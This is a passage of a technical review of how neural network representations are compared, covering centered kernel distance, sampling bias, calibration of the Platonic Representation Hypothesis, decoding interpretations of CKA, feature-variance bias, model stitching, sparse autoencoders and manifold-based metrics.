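They report that recording even a moderate number of neurons led to severe underestimates of the similarity between models and primate visual cortex, and that their method recovered much of the missing similarity. The method cannot recover components that the recording has thoroughly mixed, because Q has no usable inverse unless there are far more neurons than inputs. The result also depends on the assumed power law, which researchers can check directly only for the recording's largest components.

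### Centered Kernel Distance

Xiong and colleagues avoid the ratio in CKA by measuring the distance between two Gram matrices instead of the angle. They call it the Centered Kernel Distance (CKD):

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y)

CKD first divides each Gram matrix by its layer's number of neurons, so the distance doesn't grow just because a layer is wider. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams had already interpreted this distance in terms of decoded signals in 2024. The formula for CKD² only adds and subtracts HSIC values, so using an unbiased estimate of each value gives an unbiased estimate of CKD². The first two terms use the correction for both inputs and neurons, while the third needs only the correction for inputs.

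No such estimate exists for CKA or the squared Procrustes distance when neurons are sampled. To prove this, Xiong and colleagues consider two uncorrelated response patterns of equal size. Every neuron in the first population has pattern one. In the second, a neuron has pattern one with probability θ and pattern two with probability 1 − θ. The true values are

CKA = θ/√(θ² + (1 − θ)²)

squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2√θ

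CKD² = 1 + θ² + (1 − θ)² − 2θ = 2(1 − θ)²

A researcher who records p neurons from the second population learns about θ only from how many of them have pattern one. The probability of each possible count is a polynomial in θ. The expected value of any estimator is an average weighted by these probabilities, so it is also a polynomial in θ. Neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance is a polynomial in θ, so no estimator of either can be unbiased over a whole range of θ. CKD² is a polynomial of degree two, and two neurons from each population are enough to estimate it without bias.

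The proof does not establish how large the bias must be, and for CKA it can be small in large samples. The proof also does not directly apply when a researcher has recorded every neuron in an artificial layer, because it relies on neurons being chosen at random.

### How the error falls with more data

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single experiment. Xiong and colleagues proved a bound on the variance of theirs:

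variance ≤ C (CKD² · ε + ε²), with ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂

The factor C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. As long as the responses stay within a fixed range, the complexity of the inputs does not affect the bound, so comparing two representations of natural images need not take more data than comparing two representations of simple shapes. Estimating how one neuron responds to every possible image is much harder, because the number of images needed grows exponentially with the number of ways they can vary.

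Because ε is a sum, the scarcest kind of data limits the accuracy. With 100 neurons from each of two brain regions and 10,000 images, ε is 0.0201. Showing a million images lowers it only to 0.0200, whereas doubling the neurons roughly halves it, to 0.0101. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend roughly equal numbers of inputs and neurons if adding either costs about the same. The bound describes how the error shrinks, but the constant in the proof is too large to give usable error bars. To estimate error bars, they suggest repeatedly resampling both the inputs and the neurons, though this method is unreliable when the distance is close to zero.

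The estimator also accounts for variation in a neuron's responses to the same stimulus. One presentation of each stimulus is enough for an unbiased estimate if these fluctuations are independent across neurons, but correlated fluctuations require two, so that the estimator can multiply responses from different presentations.

Three sets of experiments support the predicted pattern:

- In random networks with one hidden layer, the true distance is known. Raising the number of input dimensions from 10 to 1,000 did not increase the relative variance. With many inputs and neurons, the relative variance even fell, because the two networks became more similar.
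- Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet gave similar results on ImageNet photographs and on unfamiliar pictures of objects against white backgrounds.
- In recordings from three visual areas of two macaques, the variance again followed the predicted pattern. The dataset has 22,248 images that each monkey saw once, and between 200 and 512 recorded neurons per area.

In the same settings, the variance of CKA did not follow such a simple rule. Xiong and colleagues also used samples of the data to rank the distances among ten systems (four networks and six brain recordings). The rankings from CKD matched those from the full data better than the rankings from CKA did, especially when the samples were small.

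That makes CKD easier to estimate but not necessarily more informative. Doubling all of a layer's activations changes CKD, and differences in overall activity between brains and networks may have made the ranking easier to reproduce. Xiong and colleagues note the role of scale and do not recommend CKD over other measures in general.

### The claim that large models converge

Sampling error matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a widely discussed claim about neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when one model processes images and another processes text. A 2025 survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, concluded that large pretrained models often have similar representations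 across architectures and types of data. Its evidence included many of the CCA and CKA studies of image classifiers, and it listed the need for robust evaluation standards as an open problem.

Huh and colleagues introduced a measure called mutual k-nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each network and counts how many appear in both lists:

neighbour overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours)/k

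For unrelated networks, each of the k neighbours in one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in the other, so the average score is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and the experiment's 1,024 image–caption pairs, this average is about 0.01, regardless of layer width.

Neighbour overlap can also detect small components that hardly affect CKA. The earlier layers [10a, s] and [10a, t] share only their large signal, a. If all three signals are Gaussian, then with 1,024 inputs and k = 10 the layers share only about a third of their neighbours, even though their CKA is 0.9999. This is because many inputs have nearly the same value of a, and the small signals determine which of those inputs are closest.

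### Which part of the convergence survives

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with three families of language models and five families of vision models, 204 model pairs in total. Layer widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so chance similarity could rise considerably with model size. The original method also reports the highest score among all pairs of layers from the two models. Deeper models have more pairs of layers and so more opportunities for a high score by chance.

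The number of layers probably matters less than their width. Gröger and colleagues show that the inflation from searching M pairs of layers grows at most in proportion to √(log M) if the chance scores for all pairs have the same mean and spread. Going from two 12-layer models to models with 32 and 40 layers raises M from 144 to 1,280 but raises √(log M) by only 20%.

To correct for both effects, they shuffled the rows of Y, so that each image no longer matched its own caption, and recalculated the score. Each shuffle applied the same new order to all layers and kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times and set a threshold τ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

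(observed score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the observed score is below τ

An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 therefore becomes 0.17.

Without calibration, CKA between vision and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's performance. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, and reduced the correlation for the Procrustes score from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A comparison of language models with video models gave a similar result, though neighbour overlap increased clearly only for the two larger video models.

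CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the exact distances between nearby inputs, also showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The calibration does not disprove global convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and 1,024 inputs are few for layers with up to 8,192 neurons, so the high chance level makes real similarity hard to detect. Gröger and colleagues say they report whether there is evidence for convergence, without proving or disproving it. Repeating the comparison with 100,000 pairs would be a good check because chance similarity would be small even without calibration.

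The correlation of 0.85 means that neighbour overlap rises steadily with performance, but most neighbours could still differ. Shuffling removes every relation between images and captions, so any shared property counts as similarity above chance. Two models that both separate maps from portraits would pass the test even if their representations had little else in common. Xiong and colleagues object that this kind of calibration cannot account for a biased selection of inputs or neurons.

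Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank criteria for similarity from weak to strong. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement by the strongest criterion, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. Even the evidence that survives calibration therefore supports a much weaker claim than the original. Gröger and colleagues similarly note that identical geometry implies identical neighbours, but not the reverse.

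*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, takes the recalibration to mean that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. This is reasonable for the CKA results but not for neighbour overlap, which remained well above chance. The critique's broader objection, that a similarity score alone cannot establish what the representations are about, applies to both. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

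## What the scores leave out about content

A similarity score does not identify the features that two layers share, even when it has no sampling error. But several scores can be interpreted exactly in terms of what a linear read-out, a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, can extract. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA and mean-square CCA measure the average agreement between read-outs from two layers over random tasks.

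### Scores as agreement between read-outs

A task here is a vector z with one target value for every input. To decode it from X, we choose the weights w that maximise

zᵀXw − ½‖w‖²

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz, so the read-out's output is XXᵀz. The same procedure on the other layer gives YYᵀz. The dot product of the two outputs measures their agreement on this task:

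agreement = zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz

Now suppose the targets are independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The product of two different targets averages zero and the square of a target averages one, so only the diagonal entries of XXᵀYYᵀ contribute:

average agreement = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Linear CKA divides this quantity by the square root of the product of each layer's average agreement with itself.

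Other penalties give different measures. In the table, uᵢ is component i of X, λᵢ is proportional to its variance, and κ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights.

| What the penalty limits | Factor by which the read-out multiplies the target's part along uᵢ | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | λᵢ | Linear CKA |
| The size of the output | 1 | Mean-square CCA, for layers of equal width |
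| Both | λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) | GULP, a distance introduced in 2022 |

The last factor is the one in canonical ridge regression. Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore means choosing what kind of decoder will use the layer. A decoder with a penalty on large weights relies on the strong components, while one without a penalty can use the weak components equally well.

### What an average over tasks conceals

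The layers [10a, s] and [10a, t] share only the large signal 10a, but their CKA is 0.9999. Almost every random target correlates slightly with a, and the read-outs from both layers multiply that part by 100, so their outputs are nearly the same. If the target is s, however, the read-out from the first layer returns s and the read-out from the second returns zero. CKA is correct as an average over random targets, but it doesn't measure how the layers differ on this one.

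Random targets are also unlike most tasks that people care about. They give two nearly identical photographs of a cat unrelated values, so a layer with far fewer neurons than inputs can decode very little of them. Harvey and colleagues show how to use a more realistic set of tasks. If Z is the average of zzᵀ over those tasks, then

average agreement = tr(XXᵀ Z YYᵀ)

Z can give more weight to tasks whose targets change smoothly across similar inputs, or it can represent a single task. With Z = ssᵀ, the agreement in the example is zero. A researcher who knows which tasks matter can therefore include them in the score, but the result no longer describes the layers in general.

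Among tasks of length one, the highest and lowest agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(XXᵀYYᵀ + YYᵀXXᵀ). For example, suppose each layer has a single neuron whose response vector has length one, and the two neurons correlate at 0.6. CKA is then 0.36. Agreement is highest, at 0.48, when the task is proportional to the sum of the two neurons' responses, and lowest, at −0.12, when it is proportional to their difference. In the lowest case, one read-out gives its neuron a positive weight and the other gives its neuron a negative weight, so their outputs correlate at −0.6.

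Harvey and colleagues also related the average to Procrustes distance. Scale both layers so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, and let P be their Procrustes distance, D² the average squared distance between the decoded outputs, and R the participation ratio of XXᵀ − YYᵀ, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Then

P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the decoded outputs are close on average. When R is large, the decoded outputs can be close even if the Procrustes distance is large. If each layer has 100 equally strong components and the two layers share none of them, P² has its maximum value of 2, but D² is only 0.02. This helps explain why Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes similarity implied a high CKA, but not the reverse.

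### Equal roles, unequal variance

An average over directions can be just as misleading for trained networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several independent features of the same input separately. The features had the same role, each determining one output.

In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs. One output had to copy a single input, which is easy. Another had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard because no weighted sum of those inputs gives the answer. The network learned both features and made no errors on held-out data.

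The researchers measured how strongly a layer represents a feature by predicting the layer's activations from the feature's value and calculating the share of variance explained. *Representation biases*, an essay by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) on what the experiments mean for neuroscience, reports that in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only around 5%.

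The easy feature therefore dominated the principal components. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one, which required at least four components. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into even lower-ranked components.

The network still depended on its weak direction. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations predicted for a feature's presence and for its absence, and added multiples of this difference to the layer's activations. Changes along the hard feature's direction could flip the hard output for every test input without affecting the easy output. These changes could be smaller than those needed to flip the easy output.

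Losing this direction would barely change CKA. Suppose each feature occupies one component, and the hard feature's component has 5% of the variance while the other's has 50%. If another network's layer were identical except for an unrelated signal in place of the hard feature, the CKA between the two layers would still be at least 0.99.

### Where the gap comes from

Learning order explains part of the difference. Networks usually learn easy features first, and the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the hard output was improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance.

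Another reason is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One network might compute it using a neuron for "at least one" (OR) and a neuron for "both" (AND), while another might use neurons for "only the first" and "only the second".

| Inputs | OR | AND | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
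| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR equals OR minus AND, and it also equals the sum of the two "only" neurons, so both layers contain it exactly. Yet if the four inputs are equally common, the linear CKA between the layers is 0.2 and their mean CCA is 0.5. The OR–AND layer cannot distinguish the two middle rows, and the other layer cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one, so no map can convert either layer fully into the other. A linear feature has no such alternative encodings, because all the simple ways of encoding it are linearly equivalent.

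Lampinen and colleagues accounted for these alternatives by predicting the activations from the complete pattern of the hard feature's four inputs, which covers every way of encoding the feature. This change alone left a large gap between the variance explained by the easy and hard features. With this change, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

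Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this gap would arise even if the network shifted its activations equally far for both. A feature that shifts the activations by a distance d on a share q of inputs has a variance of q(1 − q)d², which is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one, a ratio of nearly three to one.

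A feature's share of the variance is not a reliable guide to how simple it is. When image classifiers had to name an object's colour, texture and shape, colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks, as expected for the easiest feature. In residual networks, shape accounted for the most, even though they learned it last. When the images contained three objects and the labels were binary, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both kinds of network. In small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. Features that transformers had to report earlier in the output tended to account for more variance.

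### How unequal variance misleads comparisons

Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks that had learned different combinations of features. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one but very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of overlapping inputs. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distances gave qualitatively similar results.

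This matters when comparing models with brains. Neuroscientists often use the similarity between two people's brain responses as a ceiling for how well a model could match either person. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the responses may differ because the two brains encode the same feature in incompatible ways, rather than because of noise. In their experiments, a network trained on several easy features matched networks trained on hard features better than those networks matched each other. It would have exceeded such a ceiling even though it could not do the hard tasks.

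One can object to the word "bias", because the features require different computations and the size of a direction has real effects, such as how large a disturbance it takes to change the output. The experiments support this objection, since new classifiers trained on a layer relied mainly on the easy feature when the easy and hard features were equally and highly predictive of the label. Kornblith and colleagues' argument that variance affects later learning therefore applies here too.

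Lampinen and colleagues accept much of the objection but reply that the inferences are biased whatever we call the representations. If a researcher concludes from a high RSA score that two networks compute the same functions, the conclusion is wrong even if the score describes the geometry correctly. They doubt that a new metric alone would solve the problem. Weighting all directions equally would introduce another bias, since their simple network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to those outputs.

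### Stitching one network into another

Model stitching comes closer to measuring content because it tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher runs the first network up to the layer with activations X, applies a small map M, and passes the result to the layers of the second network that normally receive Y. Training adjusts only M. The researcher then compares the combined network's accuracy with that of the second network alone.

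A linear stitch resembles a regression of Y on X but has a different objective. Regression minimises ‖Y − XM‖², so every direction in Y counts according to its variance. Stitching minimises the task loss, so a direction counts only if the second network's later layers need it. For three of the examples, with a linear layer after the stitch, the results are:

| X → Y | What the later layer needs | Linear CKA | Regression R² for Y | Best linear stitch |
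|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10a, s] → [10b, s] | s | 0.0001 | 0.01 | No loss |
| [10a, s] → [10a, t] | t | 0.9999 | 0.99 | No information about t |
| [OR, AND] → [only the first, only the second] | XOR | 0.2 | 0.33 | No loss |

The bottom row also shows that stitching can succeed without reproducing the second network's features. The map can set both neurons to (OR − AND)/2, so each outputs 0.5 when exactly one input is 1. Neither neuron outputs 0.5 in the second network, but their sum is correct. The stitch might fail if the next layer applied a threshold to each neuron.

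A flexible map can also learn part of the task. If the classes are easy to read from X, the map can send each class to a point that the later layers label correctly, whatever features those layers normally use. Stitching from an untrained network gives a baseline, because its accuracy does not depend on features learned by the first network. A successful stitch shows that X contains what the second network's later layers need for this task, but not that the first network uses the same information. The result can also differ when stitching in the other direction or on another task.

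*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) studies ways to connect networks without training a map on the task. One method replaces each activation vector with its similarities, usually cosines, to the activations of a fixed set of reference inputs called anchors. Both networks process the same anchors, or matching ones such as images and their captions, so a decoder trained on these similarities from one network can accept them from another. Another method uses the anchors to estimate a direct translation between layers, such as a linear map or a rotation. Moschella reports that such connections work across architectures and types of data, for classification, retrieval and generation.

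Without task training, the map can't learn the answers, so success is more informative about the layers. But cosine similarities depend mainly on the large components. For [10a, s] and [10b, s], the anchor similarities would mainly reflect a in one network and b in the other, so a decoder for s would get little usable information. A trained stitch avoids this problem for this pair.

### Matching features across models

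Neither stitching nor CKA produces a list of shared features. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to construct one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the fⱼ equal to zero

Each direction dⱼ has length one, and fⱼ measures how strongly the feature is present in the input. Researchers can inspect the inputs with a large fⱼ to work out what the feature responds to. To compare two models, they train an autoencoder on each, run both on the same inputs, and pair features whose values correlate strongly. This resembles the neuron matching of Li and colleagues, but it matches learned directions instead of neurons, so it can handle features spread over many neurons.

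The correlation between two features does not depend on their strength. The layers [3u₁, u₂] and [3u₁, 3u₂], whose CKA is 0.78, would match perfectly if the autoencoders recovered u₁ and u₂. Conversely, two layers could share a few dominant features and have a CKA near 1, even if hundreds of weaker features had no match in the other layer.

All this assumes that the autoencoders find the features in the first place. Lampinen and colleagues warn that training an autoencoder to minimise squared reconstruction error favours features with high variance. A simple case shows how. Suppose a feature moves the activations by a distance d on a share q of inputs, along a direction no other feature uses, and training minimises (d − f)² + βf, where β is the penalty for using the feature. The best value is f = d − β/2, or zero if d is smaller than β/2. Including the feature lowers the average loss by

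q(d − β/2)²

If the dictionary can represent only some features, training favours the common and strong ones. The dictionary omits the weakest features, however often they occur, so matching cannot count them as shared or unshared.

The dictionaries may also divide the same content differently. If one has a single feature for dogs and the other has separate features for terriers and poodles, a one-to-one pairing would underestimate what the models share. One control is to train two autoencoders on the same layer from different seeds. If many of their features fail to match, finding a similar share of unmatched features between two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

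### Combining several scores

A different response is to keep the existing scores but use several at once. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models, all pretrained on the same set of ImageNet photographs. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, and tested whether each score was higher within families than between them. They measured the separation as

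d′ = (mean within families − mean between families)/√(average of the two variances)

RSA scored 3.95 at separating the families, CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59. Linear regression between layers separated them less well. Soft matching pairs neurons directly but allows a neuron to divide its weight among several partners, so the layers can have different widths. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast in brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images, when they tried to separate ten visual regions while matching the same region across people.

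They then combined the scores with similarity network fusion, a method from genetics. Each score defines a network in which the nodes are models and the links are stronger between more similar models. The method repeatedly updates each network P from the average of the others:

new P = S × (average of the other networks) × Sᵀ

S contains only each model's links to its five nearest neighbours under that score. Weak links that appear under one score tend to disappear, while links that appear under several scores remain. The final average separated the model families more sharply than any single score and gave a clearer hierarchy of visual regions.

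The benchmark tests how well a score detects how researchers built a model, rather than what the model represents. If a transformer and a convolutional network learned identical features, a score that rated them as similar would do worse on the benchmark. Fusing scores also cannot restore information that all of them omit. CKA and RSA weight directions in almost the same way, so their agreement partly counts the same evidence twice.

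Scores that don't depend on rotation also ignore how a layer divides its signals among individual neurons. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that changed how neurons' responses were organised while keeping the decoding-based scores matched. It proposes treating each neuron as a point, placed according to its responses, and comparing the two clouds of points by the distances within each. The paper acknowledges that the designers of RSA, CKA and Procrustes measures never meant them to establish that two networks work the same way.

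### Geometry along the data

*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) changes the kind of distance used in the comparison. It assumes that the inputs vary along a surface with few dimensions, even if each input has many pixels. A network may lay this surface out flat or roll it up like a Swiss roll. Rolling it up doesn't change distances along the surface, but it does change straight-line distances through the space of neurons, and therefore CKA and Procrustes distance.

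Their method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), compares how two networks stretch the surface around each input. Let δ be a small step along the surface, and let J₁ and J₂ be the matrices of derivatives that convert this step into changes in the two layers' activations. The ratio ‖J₁δ‖/‖J₂δ‖ compares how far the activations move. At each input,

local similarity = smallest ratio over all directions δ / largest ratio over all directions δ

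MSA averages this over the inputs. Suppose the surface has two directions, a and s, and compare the representations [10a, s] and [10a, 3s]. The ratio of their stretches is 1 along a and 1/3 along s, so MSA is 0.33, while CKA is 0.997. MSA depends on the relative stretch in each direction, even when that direction has little variance.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino report that common measures gave high similarity between networks in the "rich" and "lazy" learning regimes, while MSA distinguished them. Training reorganises the hidden layers in the rich regime but leaves them close to their random starting point in the lazy regime. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also used MSA to compare the internal dynamics of recurrent and state-space models on a memory task, and to compare text-to-image diffusion models under different levels of guidance.

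MSA has limitations too. If one network stretches the surface around cats ten times as much as the other, equally in all directions, the local similarity is still 1. If one network almost erases a direction that the other keeps, the similarity falls almost to zero, even if that direction carries only noise. It also needs derivatives, which are easy to compute in an artificial network but hard to estimate from brain recordings.

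Whether to measure distance along the surface depends on how the next layer uses the activations. The flat and rolled sheets have the same distances along the surface, but a linear read-out can recover a position only along the flat one. The dispute over invariance therefore applies to bending as well as stretching.

### Meaning, use, and nonlinear or rare features

None of these similarity scores depends on what the inputs depict. If we put the rows of X and Y in a new order, the same for both, CKA does not change:

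tr(PXXᵀPᵀ · PYYᵀPᵀ) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ)

where P is the matrix that reorders the rows. The score would be the same if the shared pattern separated indoor from outdoor scenes instead of animals from vehicles. To find out what a direction means, researchers need labels, or they have to examine the inputs that activate it.

The formulas for CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance also leave out the weights of the later layers, so they cannot show whether a network uses what it represents. Interventions such as the label-flipping experiment can show this, but researchers have to decide which directions to test. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually find candidates with PCA, regression or clustering, which favour strong features. An experiment may then confirm that a strong feature matters but miss others that also contribute. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description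 of the network's behaviour, which would reveal outputs that the known features do not explain. Such a description may not be feasible for a brain or a large model.

Linear scores can miss a nonlinear relationship completely. Suppose x and y are independent signals that each equal 1 or −1 equally often, X = [x, y], and Y has one neuron that outputs their product. X determines Y exactly, but linear CKA and CCA are both 0. RBF CKA, with σ equal to the median distance, is 0.17. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can use information in a form designed to be unreadable without the key. The example shows that failing to decode a feature does not prove its absence, although such systems are too slow for many practical uses and networks may have good reasons to keep information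 in simpler forms.

Rare features have almost no effect on CKA. Suppose a feature in a layer with a participation ratio of 16 shifts the activations by their typical length on one input in 1,000. It accounts for about 0.1% of the variance, and replacing it with an unrelated signal lowers CKA by about 0.00002. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no example of the feature, and then no score computed from that sample can reflect it.
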